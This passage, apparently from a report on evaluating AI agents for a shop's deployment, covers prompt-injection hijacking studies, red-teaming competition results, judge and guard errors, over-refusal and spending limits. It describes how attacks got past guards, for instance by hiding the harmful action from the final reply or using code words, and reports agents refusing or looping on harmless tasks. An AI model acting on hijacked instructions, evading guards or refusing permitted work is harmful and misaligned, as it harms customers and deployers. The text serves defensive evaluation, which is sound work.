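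*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases with 100 risky office workflows, each paired with a harmless twin that ends in the same action and differs only in the earlier steps. In one pair, the agent publishes a sale price with or without the required approval. In another, it sends a marketing partner a form that contains either totals or details of individual customers.

A checker that saw only the final action and the company's policies detected 9% of the violations. An auditor, also a language model, that received the earlier steps and relevant records too detected 96%. It also passed 94% of the harmless twins, so it did not reach that score by flagging every notification. Besides seeing the whole history, a checker had to work out the facts that the policy depends on, such as who the recipient was and whether anyone had approved the action. One rule-based guard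 that read the earlier steps but did not work out these facts failed to prevent 92% of these violations.

Cong and colleagues chose workflows whose final action looks innocent. The 9% is largely a result of that choice, so it is not an estimate of what an action-only check would miss in ordinary work. They also audited four weeks of logs from a real e-commerce marketing agent. Outcomes violated policy in 8% of cases, but the auditor found an unresolved violation in 61%, including unsent campaign drafts that contained restricted information. Cong and colleagues define both measures as shares of risky workflows, so neither is a rate over all the agent's work. Still, the audit is a reason for the shop to check what its agent is about to send as well as what has already caused a complaint.

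### Attacks that adapt and attacks that repeat

The harms discussed so far come from the agent's own mistakes or its users' requests. In agent hijacking, which Anthropic tested in the browser, the harm comes from a third party's hidden instructions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which NIST published in January 2025, describes experiments on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests ran in AgentDojo, a public framework that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task and came across text written to make it carry out a harmful one.

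The strongest attack already in use succeeded in 11% of cases. A team from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks against this model using some of the workspace tasks, and tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases against the same, unchanged model. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although they weren't designed for them. An attack success rate therefore depends on the set of attacks used, and a low rate against a public set may only mean that the developer trained the model against those attacks.

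CAISI also tested the effect of repeating attacks. On five harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the team attempted each task 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. By the same formula, at least one of 25 attempts at 57% each would almost certainly succeed, but CAISI observed a rate of 80%. Real attempts are not independent. Some attacks work nearly every time and others hardly ever, so repeating them changes little. If half of all attacks always worked and half never did, the success rate would be 50% after one attempt and after a hundred. The formula is useful as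 a warning, but the shop should measure repeated attacks directly.

### The large red-teaming competition

Public competitions attract more attackers than a laboratory can employ. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that CAISI helped to analyse. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which the agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that at least one attack succeeded against every model, but that some models were much more vulnerable than others. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

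These rates depend on what the organisers counted. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% is also a share of attempts, but attackers succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. When the researchers later reran 2,679 attacks that had each worked against at least one model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5. A deployer can use the share of scenarios to judge whether a determined attacker can get through at all, while the rate per attempt is closer to what is needed to forecast harm.

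The organisers also defined success more narrowly than the shop would. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about half of those its final reply showed no sign of it. A customer loses the money whether or not the agent reports the attack, so the relevant figure for harm is nearer 16% than the organisers' 8.5%.

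In other respects the test overstates the danger, because attackers could see the conversation, knew exactly which action they had to trigger and received feedback on their attempts. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models they tested are no longer current, and the organisers have repeated the competition with newer ones, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

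### From a test rate to a deployment rate

Nobody's traffic consists entirely of attacks, so the shop cannot compare an attack success rate with its 1% gate directly. It has to weight the rate by the share of episodes that are hostile:

*harmful rate = hostile share × attack success rate + ordinary share × harmful rate on ordinary traffic.*

Suppose 0.5% of episodes contain an attack, and 20% of attacks succeed. Attacks add 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, to the rate of harm. Configuration E does harm in 0.4% of ordinary episodes, so its total is about 0.5%, half the gate's limit.

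For most deployers, the hostile share of traffic is the least certain number in this calculation. The 0.5% used here is an assumption, but E would stay within the gate until about 3% of its traffic was hostile. The attack success rate is also uncertain, because attackers adapt. If it rose from 11% to 81%, as in CAISI's experiment, attacks would add about 0.4 percentage points to E's harm rate instead of about 0.06, bringing the total to 0.8%. The shop should therefore calculate the harm rate for several plausible values of both the hostile share and the attack success rate.

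The evaluation should also use a separate test to measure how often attacks succeed. A random sample of 1,000 episodes would contain about five attacks, of which one might succeed, and five is too few to estimate a success rate.

If one person attacks the agent ten times, the formula should count ten hostile episodes and use the success rate per attempt. Applying the 40% chance of at least one success to each episode would count the repeated attempts twice. The 40% figure is useful when a single successful attack can do lasting damage, for instance by copying the customer database, because the shop then needs to know how likely an attacker is to get through at least once.

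The part of the formula that covers ordinary mistakes is seldom zero. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested three agents for data leaks on 12 realistic tasks, including customer support, with no attacker involved. None of the three was fully correct and fully safe on every task. In the shop example, ordinary mistakes cause four times as much harm as attacks, so a deployer who reported only the attack success rate would miss most of the harm.

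### When the judge is wrong

Reading 1,000 logs for each configuration is slow, so the shop will probably use a language model as the judge. Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful episodes and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If Configuration E's true rate is 0.4%, the judge catches 3.2 of the 4 harmful episodes on average and flags about 10 of the 996 clean ones. That makes about 13 flags, three quarters of them false, and a measured rate of 1.3%. Configuration E therefore fails a 1% gate even though its true rate is below 1%.

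This problem is severe when harm is rare, because false flags come from clean episodes and nearly all episodes are clean. Measured against human labels, the auditor in LatentRiskBench caught 97% of risky cases and wrongly flagged 12% of clean ones. That is good enough to distinguish risky workflows from their twins, but on the shop's traffic the auditor would report a harm rate of about 12%. At the 2.5% false-flag rate from Cong and colleagues' field audit, it would still report nearly 3%. The detector in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) caught 63.6% of violations and, on one benchmark, flagged 5 of 51 runs that a committee of language models had labelled clean. At that false-flag rate, the shop's reported rate would be around 10%.

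Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for diagnostic tests. For harmful episodes it reads

*true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate).*

In the example, this is (1.316% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 0.4%. To estimate the judge's two error rates, the shop has people label a separate set of episodes and compares their labels with the judge's. If the reported rate is below the false-flag rate, the formula gives a negative number, which the shop should read as too little harm for this judge to measure.

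The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the false-flag rate. If the true value were 0.5% instead of 1%, a reported 1.3% would mean a harmful rate of 1.0%, right at the gate. With 200 hand-labelled clean episodes, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, more than twice the rate itself. Lee and colleagues recommend putting more labelling effort into whichever error contributes more uncertainty. When harm is rare, this means labelling mostly clean episodes.

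It may be simpler for a person to check every flagged episode. With 13 flags in 1,000 episodes, this takes an afternoon at most. The person would confirm about three as harmful, and dividing by the judge's catch rate of 80% gives about four, which is the true number. The shop still needs examples of harm to estimate the catch rate. It can write some itself, modeled on LatentRiskBench, and pair each with a similar but harmless example to test whether the judge wrongly flags it.

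Comparing two configurations introduces another error if the judge's error rates are measured once and used for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse the comparison, with high apparent confidence in the wrong answer. Suppose D's true harm rate is 0.7% and E's is 0.4%, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of D's clean episodes and 1.5% of E's, perhaps because E's replies are longer. If the shop uses the 1% to correct both measured harm rates, it gets 0.7% for D and 1.0% for E.

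Fixed rules have the same problem. Cartagena and Teixeira used program code instead of a model to detect forbidden calls, and tested it on legitimate tasks. It flagged 3.8% of those episodes overall, but 14.2% of DeepSeek V3.2's and none of Claude's. Some flags were arguably deserved. In one case, DeepSeek requested the entire configuration after finding the single setting it needed. The shop should therefore estimate the judge's error rates separately for each agent configuration, or have people check the flags for all of them.

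### Counting severity separately

E's four harmful episodes were three mistaken refunds and one disclosure. If all four had been disclosures, the rate would still be 0.4%, but the shop would have a much bigger problem. Abbas and colleagues therefore give each class of failure its own probability per request.

The 57% average success rate across CAISI's five hijacking tasks weights them equally, which hides large differences between them. The mildest task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was to send the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Attacks succeeded far less often at stealing files, but one such theft would matter more than many unwanted emails. Running a malicious script had serious consequences and often succeeded, so it is the first risk to fix.

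A count of harmful episodes also treats an episode with one disclosure the same as an episode with five hundred. *SOCpilot* (2026), which evaluated models that help respond to security incidents, therefore reports the number of serious violations per run and the number of violations at each severity level, alongside the share of runs with any violation. The shop can similarly record what happened in each harmful episode, how many customers it affected and how much money was involved. The gate's statistical test addresses how certain the shop can be about a class of harm with only one or two recorded cases.

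### Reporting over-refusal beside harm

The harmful rate means little without the over-refusal rate, because an agent that refuses every request never makes an unauthorised refund. *SEAM* (2026) illustrates this for agents that operate a computer. It pairs each risky task with a harmless twin, and the hazard appears only on the screen, not in the user's request. The open-weight and flagship models carried out the harmful action in 17.5 to 51.9% of risky tasks even with reasoning turned on, while completing over 90% of the twins. A group of proprietary models seldom did the harm but left much of the harmless work undone. Claude Opus 5, for example, stopped on 23.8 to 32.5% of harmless tasks, depending on the configuration. GPT-6.1-sol at high effort took the harmful action only 0.2% of the time, but that result is less good than it looks, because in 93% of the risky runs it looped until it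 reached the step limit.

GPT-6.1-sol's result was a failure to finish, and the shop should record such failures separately from refusals. *AgentBoundary* (2026) makes the same distinction by counting over-refusal only when a valid task was left undone because of a refusal. Some refusals are correct. For example, the agent should refuse a customer who asks for a refund a year too late, and the shop should not count that refusal against it. The judge in *BLINDSPOT* (2026) checks for unsafe actions and refusals in separate steps, and labels each refusal as justified or unnecessary.

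Averaging harm and over-refusal into a single safety score, a common practice, conceals which of them changed. Suppose a stricter prompt cuts the harmful rate on a set of risky requests from 4% to 1% and raises over-refusal on legitimate ones from 6% to 9%. The average is 5% before and after. An agent that carries out every request and one that refuses every request would both score 50%, even though the first would lose the shop's money and the second would send every customer to the support desk.

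## What safety measures cost, and what savings do to safety

A deployer cannot set cost and safety separately, because the same settings determine both. A guard model adds the cost of its own calls and blocks some legitimate requests. A cheaper model makes different mistakes, some of them harmful. For each setting, the deployer needs to know how it changes the bill, how much harm it prevents or causes, and how many legitimate requests it blocks.

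### The price of an avoided harmful episode

The shop's table has two pairs of configurations that differ only in whether they use the guard model. Adding the guard to the small model (C to D) costs an extra $20 per 1,000 episodes and reduces harmful episodes from 24 to 7, which is about $1.18 for each one prevented. Adding it to the large model (A to B) costs an extra $40 per 1,000 episodes and prevents 4 harmful episodes, at $10 each.

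The guard works about equally well in both cases, removing 71% of the small model's harm and 67% of the large model's. But the large model leaves less harm to remove, and guarding it costs twice as much. In general,

*price per avoided harmful episode = added cost per episode ÷ (harmful rate without the measure × share of harm it prevents).*

The safer the agent already is, the more each further improvement costs. If the shop gave D a second guard that cost another $20 and caught the same share of the remaining harm, it would pay about $4 for each harmful episode avoided, over three times as much as for the first guard. The actual cost would probably be higher, because two similar guards tend to miss the same cases.

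Both guarded configurations also lose two percentage points of task success, or 20 more failures per 1,000 episodes. If each failure takes $3 of staff time, as in the earlier calculation, this adds $60 and raises the cost of avoiding one harmful episode to $4.71 for the small model and $25 for the large one. The extra failures then account for most of the guard's cost to the shop. The large model's figures are based on a difference of only four episodes, so another test could give quite different costs.

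### What a guard can lose

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, define three quantities for judging a guard:

- Residual risk is the probability that the guard accepts an output, given that the output is harmful.
- Lost utility is the average drop in the output's usefulness after filtering, *E[U(y) − U(y′)]*, where *y* is the model's output, *y′* is what the guard lets through, and *U* is a score that suits the task.
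- Lost usability combines the probability that the guard rejects a safe output with the delay it adds.

For configuration D, residual risk is 7 in 24, or 29%, if the guard accounts for the whole difference from C. Lost utility is the two-point drop in task success. The quantities overlap because a wrongly blocked refund counts against both utility and usability. None of them includes the guard's running cost.

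Kumar and colleagues argue that reducing residual risk always makes one of the other two worse. This is nearly true by definition when a deployer makes one guard stricter, because the stricter setting blocks everything the looser one did and more, and some of the extra blocks will be mistakes. But it doesn't follow that if one guard is safer than another, it must also be slower or refuse more.

Their own measurements include several exceptions. They scored guards by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. With GPT-4o as the guard, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the score on one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules) from 0.819 to 0.897 and increased the delay from 1.0 to 4.8 seconds. A more detailed prompt without the reasoning scored slightly higher, at 0.909, and took 1.5 seconds. On another set, Mistral Large's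 score fell from 0.963 with the detailed prompt to 0.789 with reasoning, and its delay rose from 1.6 to 8.7 seconds.

A good score on harmless prompts can also be misleading. Azure Content Safety scored a perfect 1.000 on harmless prompts that look harmful but 0.010 on one set of harmful prompts, evidently because it flagged almost nothing in either set. Enkrypt AI's product did well on both kinds of prompt, with a delay of about 0.05 seconds. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, so a deployer should repeat that comparison before relying on it.

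### Slow guards and fast guards

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six guards on a simulated household robot whose actions GPT-4o planned. They gave the robot 300 dangerous instructions, disguised by five kinds of attack, and 300 safe ones. The delays in the table are each guard's own processing time on safe tasks. The last column gives the share of attacks that ended in harm in the simulator.

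| Guard | How it decides | Mean delay per episode | Attacks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | Applies fixed rules to each action | 0.00 s | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard or EMBGuard, text only | Calls a trained classifier once per check | 0.60 s or less | 19.6–21.2% |
| RoboGuard | Uses a language model to fit rules to the scene, then checks the plan | 7.59 s | 23.9% |
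| MADRA | Has several language-model agents debate the instruction | 9.72 s | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | Reasons about every action with a language model | 22.81 s | 5.8% |

RoboSafe, the slowest guard, allowed the least harm, but mostly by stopping almost everything. It intervened in 93% of attacks and 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11% of the safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guard. A program that blocked 91% of all requests at random would have left harm in about 4% of attacks, without any delay. The robot would then have completed only about 6% of the safe tasks, so RoboSafe's reasoning helped, but very little for the 23 seconds it took.

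Llama Guard distinguished attacks from safe requests much better. When it read the instruction before the robot made a plan, it intervened in 60% of attacks but only 2.7% of safe requests. RoboGuard took over ten times as long and allowed slightly more harm.

When a guard runs also affects cost. When Llama Guard blocked an instruction before planning, the episode took only 2 to 6% as long as it would have without a guard. When it checked the finished plan instead, blocked episodes took 30 to 88% as long, because the planning had already happened. A shop that screens incoming requests can avoid the remaining model calls whenever it blocks one. However, this screen cannot catch an agent that later picks the wrong customer, so the shop still needs a check before the refund.

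Giving the guard more input did not always help. Llama Guard missed 54% of attacks at the first stage when it received the robot's camera image as well as the text, compared with 40% when it received only the text. At the planning stage, the image also cut false alarms from 22% to 12%, so it acted much like a looser threshold. These results come from a simulator and an old planning model, and the delays would differ on other hardware. But the guards' overall ranking was the same when DeepSeek-V3.2 did the planning.

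For long episodes, how a guard handles history matters most. Many guards that use a language model reread the whole episode at every step, so their total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, as the agent's does. *DreamGuard* instead keeps a numerical summary of fixed size, which it updates after each step and uses to predict whether the next action is dangerous and whether risk is building up. A check took 25 milliseconds on average, compared with about 6.3 seconds for GuardAgent, which reasons with a language model. Checking all 30 calls of a long episode would take DreamGuard less than a second and GuardAgent over three minutes.

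DreamGuard's speed varied less across benchmarks than its accuracy did. Its developers trained it and set its thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift. On held-out runs from that benchmark, it flagged 96% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 4% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, with the same thresholds, it flagged 77% of unsafe runs and 29% of safe ones. A deployer would have to reset the thresholds using its own traffic. Even a false-alarm rate of 3.7% would stop about 36 of configuration C's 976 harmless episodes. At $3 of staff time each, that would cost $108, over five times what the shop's guard costs to run.

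### Making a strong guard cheap

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that screen for jailbreaks, chiefly attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The successor adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

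In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced a system that checked the request and the reply separately. Attackers could get past it by hiding an answer in code words, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The new system used one classifier that reads the reply together with the request, which took 50% more compute. The team then added a smaller classifier in front, which used about a third as much compute, and sent only the exchanges it flagged to the larger one. In the final version, a linear probe does the first screening. The probe applies a simple formula to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no compute.

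| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving follows from a short formula. If the first check costs *c₁* per request and passes a share *f* on to a second check that costs *c₂*, the average cost is

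*c₁ + f × c₂.*

With the small classifier first, *c₁* was about a third of *c₂* and *f* was about 10%, so the first check accounted for 77% of the total cost. Replacing that check with a nearly free probe therefore cut the cost by another factor of eight. The two-stage design produced only part of the earlier saving, because an updated version of the larger classifier was already three times cheaper when used alone.

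The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better protection. One success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.6 per 198,000, which is above the old system's measured rate of 3.7 per 198,000. The improvement in refusals also depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the version of the old system in the table refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it. Still, it is far cheaper than the old system and shows no sign of being weaker, which is not what we would expect if "no free lunch" held strictly.

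The shop can copy only part of this, because a probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent a closed model do not have. They can put a cheap classifier before an expensive one, but harmful episodes that the cheap one misses never reach the expensive one. If the cheap one catches 95% of harmful episodes and the expensive one catches 90% of those, together they catch about 86%.

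A check can also avoid delay by running alongside the agent. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI sometimes does this with a slower model that reasons about safety. Such a check may report an agent's unauthorised refund after the money has gone, so it makes more sense for actions the shop can reverse, with a blocking check for the rest. Monitoring actions at scale is also expensive. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use in GPT-6 Astra's public deployment, at what OpenAI calls a significant compute cost.

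### Paying for more candidate plans

An agent can also use more computation on its own decisions by drafting several actions before taking one. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on harm that arises without an attacker, such as an agent deleting protected files to finish a clean-up task. In their method, the model first writes three to five safety rules for the task. It then drafts several candidate actions, combines the best and rewrites the worst. GPT-4o picks the final action, or stops the run if every candidate breaks the rules.

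| Candidates | Unsafe episodes | Helpfulness score | Tokens per task | Model calls | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 18.84% | 6.71 | 1,030 | 4.6 | 2.56 s |
| 1 | 8.57% | 6.36 | 2,010 | 8.2 | 4.50 s |
| 3 | 4.35% | 6.52 | 4,890 | 24.4 | 9.30 s |
| 5 | 4.29% | 6.73 | 6,830 | 34.5 | 12.50 s |

Going from the ordinary agent to one candidate takes about 9,500 extra tokens for each unsafe episode avoided, and going from one candidate to three takes about 68,000. Going from three to five used 40% more tokens with no measurable safety gain. The percentages of unsafe episodes with three and five candidates are what 3 in 69 and 3 in 70 would give, so the number of unsafe episodes may not have changed.

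A deployer should try a safety prompt before LCO, because the prompt is cheaper. On GPT-3.5, Wan and colleagues found that a prompt telling the model to put safety before the task left 6.99% of episodes unsafe, the same as LCO, and scored higher for helpfulness. On GPT-4, LCO was much safer, with 6.99% of episodes unsafe compared with 16.23% for the prompt. The exact rates are uncertain, since a separate test of LCO's components gives 0.69% for the same method and model. The scores also came from a GPT-4 judge, which may well miss the same problems as the GPT-4o model that selected the actions.

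Results also depend on how the system chooses among the candidates. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) adds a safe refusal to the list and scores every candidate for helpfulness and risk relative to that refusal. A small optimisation program then finds the most helpful choice, or random mixture of choices, whose average risk stays under a cap. If nothing useful fits under the cap, the system refuses. With the same model scoring risk, this method recovered 81 more responses that people judged safe than the best simple filter, which rejects any candidate above a fixed risk score. The shop could therefore get more from candidates it has already paid for. For proposed refunds, this works only if the harness holds them all back until the system has chosen.

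### Whether more reasoning makes an agent safer

Reasoning effort is the easiest setting to raise, and its cost is easy to estimate. In the 30-turn episode from the section on cost, output makes up $0.0675 of GPT-5.4 mini's $0.1575 total. If higher effort doubled the output without changing the number of turns, the episode would cost 43% more, and more still if the harness kept the reasoning in later prompts. The episode would also reach a hard spending limit sooner.

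How reasoning effort affects harm depends on why the agent would go wrong. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the harmful aim of a request was scattered in fragments across a long text. GPT-oss-120b gave more safe responses at higher effort, though each increase helped less than the last and some unsafe responses remained. In most of its unsafe responses at low effort, it had combined the fragments but not identified the result as harmful. More reasoning plausibly helps with this kind of failure, although the reasoning traces alone cannot prove that it was the cause.

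Reasoning can make an agent less safe when the agent trusts a bad instruction. *Risky-Bench* (2026) compared four models with reasoning on and off. When the attack came through a source the agent treated as authoritative, reasoning tended to make the outcome worse, because the agent built a consistent justification for obeying. When the attack used misleading material in the agent's surroundings, the effect was weaker and sometimes favourable. For attacks through the user's request or the agent's memory, the effect varied by model.

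More reasoning effort does not always make the same model safer. In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents were safest at medium effort, ahead of both no reasoning and high effort. In English, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next had a lower score for harm done than the non-reasoning version (65.2% compared with 72.8%), but attacks succeeded against it about as often (87.5% compared with 85.2%). In Ukrainian and Telugu, it was safer than the non-reasoning version.

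*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. A small trained classifier could largely predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse, before the model had written any visible reasoning. If the decision is mostly settled by then, more reasoning can change little. Intervening while the model was answering either had little effect or reduced successful attacks by increasing over-refusal. These findings fit the long-context result if reasoning helps mainly when the model has to work out what someone is asking for. The shop should therefore measure harm and over-refusal at each effort level.

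### How savings concentrate harm

Cheaper models, routers and compression save money because most requests are easy. They can also cause harm, because a test made up mostly of easy requests barely measures how they handle the few where a mistake is serious.

Suppose 20 of the shop's 1,000 requests are risky, such as a request to change an address just before a refund. The guarded large model (B) causes harm in 5% of these and the guarded small model (D) in 30%, while each causes harm once in the other 980. This gives the totals in the table, 2 for B and 7 for D. D's five extra harmful episodes all come from the risky 2% of requests.

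A router that sends short, simple-looking requests to the small model would probably send these 20 there too. Sending them to the large model instead would cost an extra 20 × $0.27 = $5.40 and avoid five harmful episodes, at $1.08 each, slightly cheaper than the shop's best guard. With the other 980 requests on the small model, the average cost would be under $0.08 and the harmful rate would match B's. Task success would stay at about 76%, so the shop would still want to route difficult requests to the large model as well. Routing should depend on both how hard a request is and how much damage a mistake could do. For address changes, a fixed rule may account for the potential damage better than a learned prediction.

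Comparing E with a random split between B and D at the same price shows what E's router contributes. Ignoring the router's own cost, that split would send 78% of requests to D and 22% to B. It would succeed in about 79% of episodes and do harm in about 6 per 1,000. E succeeds more often and does harm less often, so its router sends the right requests to the large model more often than chance would.

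Replacing B with E saves $210 per 1,000 episodes and adds two harmful ones, so it saves $105 per added harmful episode. The 30 additional failures cost $90 in staff time, which reduces the saving to $60 per added harmful episode. This is the same calculation as for the guard, in reverse. If a deployer pays $25 to avoid each harmful episode in one part of the system but accepts harmful episodes in another part to save $5 each, moving money from the first part to the second can reduce total harm without increasing spending.

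Guard models' errors can be concentrated in hard cases. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. A shop that switched to a smaller guard to save money might turn away many customers with complicated but legitimate claims, yet see almost no change in its average refusal rate.

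Compression makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely, removing parts of it, or training a smaller model to imitate it. Developers usually check that average accuracy has hardly changed, but this is weak evidence about harm. A compressed model that matches the original's behavior in 99% of episodes still behaves differently in 10 of every 1,000, which equals the shop's entire allowance for harm. Those ten changes may be harmless differences in wording, or several may be refunds the original would have refused. Some statistical methods can limit this risk, but they need test cases in which the harm could occur. The shop should run both models on the same set of risky requests and read every episode where their actions differ. It should also retest the guard, particularly if the guard uses a probe, because compression changes the internal numbers that the probe reads.

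## Setting the cost ceiling and the safety gate

The shop's ceiling is a mean of $0.20 per episode, and its gate is 1% harmful episodes. Both limits are incomplete, because a single episode can cost far more than the mean and the gate counts a mistaken refund the same as a leaked address.

### Three kinds of ceiling

A ceiling on average cost limits the total bill but does little to limit the cost of any one episode. Configuration E's 1,000 test episodes cost $130 in total, $70 less than the ceiling allows. An agent stuck in a loop could spend that entire $70 in one episode, and E would still meet the ceiling.

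A percentile limit caps the share of expensive episodes. The shop might require, for example, that at least 99% of episodes cost $0.50 or less. E just meets this limit, because 990 of its episodes cost $0.40 or less and the other ten cost $2.20. If the number of $2.20 episodes doubled, the mean would rise only to about $0.15, well within the ceiling, but E would fail the percentile limit, so the shop would notice the problem sooner. The limit still allows the most expensive 1% of episodes to cost any amount.

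A hard stop ends an episode once its spending reaches a set amount. It is the only one of these ceilings that works while the agent is running, so a deployer needs one to limit what an agent spends when it gets stuck in a loop. It also has side effects that the other two do not.

### What a hard stop does to an episode

Suppose the shop stops every episode at $1. E's ten $2.20 episodes now end early, which saves $12 per 1,000 episodes and lowers the mean cost from $0.13 to about $0.12. The $10 spent on those ten episodes is wasted, and a member of staff takes over each one at $3. If all ten would have succeeded, the ceiling saves $12 but adds $30 in staff time. Each stop saves $1.20 and each lost success costs $3, so the ceiling saves money only if fewer than 40% of the long episodes would have succeeded. The shop should check how its long episodes ended before it sets the ceiling.

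A stop can also leave an action half done. If the agent has issued a refund but not yet recorded it, the person who takes over may issue it again. The harness should therefore check the remaining budget before the agent starts a multi-step action, and keep a small reserve for finishing the action and writing a note on what the agent has done. It can also check before each model call, since it can calculate the call's maximum cost from the prompt length and the output limit it sets.

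Stopping a run early also affects safety measurements, because it hides any harm that would have come later in the run. Suppose each call carries a 0.05% risk of a harmful action, independently of the others. An episode of 10 calls would then cause harm about 0.5% of the time, and an episode of 30 calls about 1.5% of the time. An agent tested with a limit of 10 calls would pass the shop's gate but fail it if the shop later raised the limit to 30. GPT-6.1-sol's low harm rate in SEAM has this weakness, because most of its risky runs ended at the step limit.

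Safety tests should use exactly the limits that will apply in deployment, and the shop should repeat the tests whenever it changes a limit. Testing with a looser limit can miss harm caused by stopping the agent, as with the repeated refund.

### Whether agents can predict their own budgets

A hard stop would waste less if the agent could recognise a hopeless task early and give up. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could do this in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, software repair and a simulated warehouse. They first let each agent run without a budget limit and recorded the full run. They then replayed each run to the same model and asked it, at each turn, to give a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible.

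The models were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, they underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that ended in failure, they judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Even on successful runs, the predicted range contained the true remaining cost about half the time in the best combination.

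Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run the first time the model declared the task impossible.

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms, as a share of predictions on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
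| Qwen3 235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The last column counts individual predictions, and each run contains many. Counted in whole runs, the policy lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Because the policy acts on the first alarm, a model that is wrong 70% of the time at each turn still has several chances to be right, which is how the savings can be this large even though the models detect failure so late.

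Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on what an episode costs. If E's failed episodes cost the average $0.13, its 150 failures per 1,000 episodes cost about $20, and early stopping would save $5 to $12. It would also lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points, which means 16 to 42 more failures and $48 to $126 in staff time, so the shop should leave it off. For a research agent with the same failure rate but failed runs that cost $20 each, early stopping would save at least $840, which could justify the lost successes.

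The true savings are also smaller than the table suggests. Asking the model for a prediction at every turn uses tokens, which Lin and colleagues deliberately left out, and they replayed old runs instead of stopping live ones. Training raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether the puzzle was still solvable from 25.5% to about 90%, but its cost ranges still missed the true figure more than half the time. Models trained on one task also kept only 17 to 36% of their score on another. A deployer can use an agent's forecast as a reason to look at a run, but the forecast is not reliable enough to control spending.

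### Limits that the agent cannot raise

Spending controls also have to withstand deliberate attacks. Because the harness resends old tool results, whoever controls one of the agent's tools can run up the deployer's bill by returning long results that prompt more calls. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes four limits that the harness, which the paper calls the host, checks before each new call. The table gives the paper's moderate settings.

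| Limit | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per turn and 50,000 per session |
| Growth since the previous call | 10,000 tokens, or 2,000 tokens if that is also more than three times the first prompt |
| Tool use | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn and 15 calls in total |
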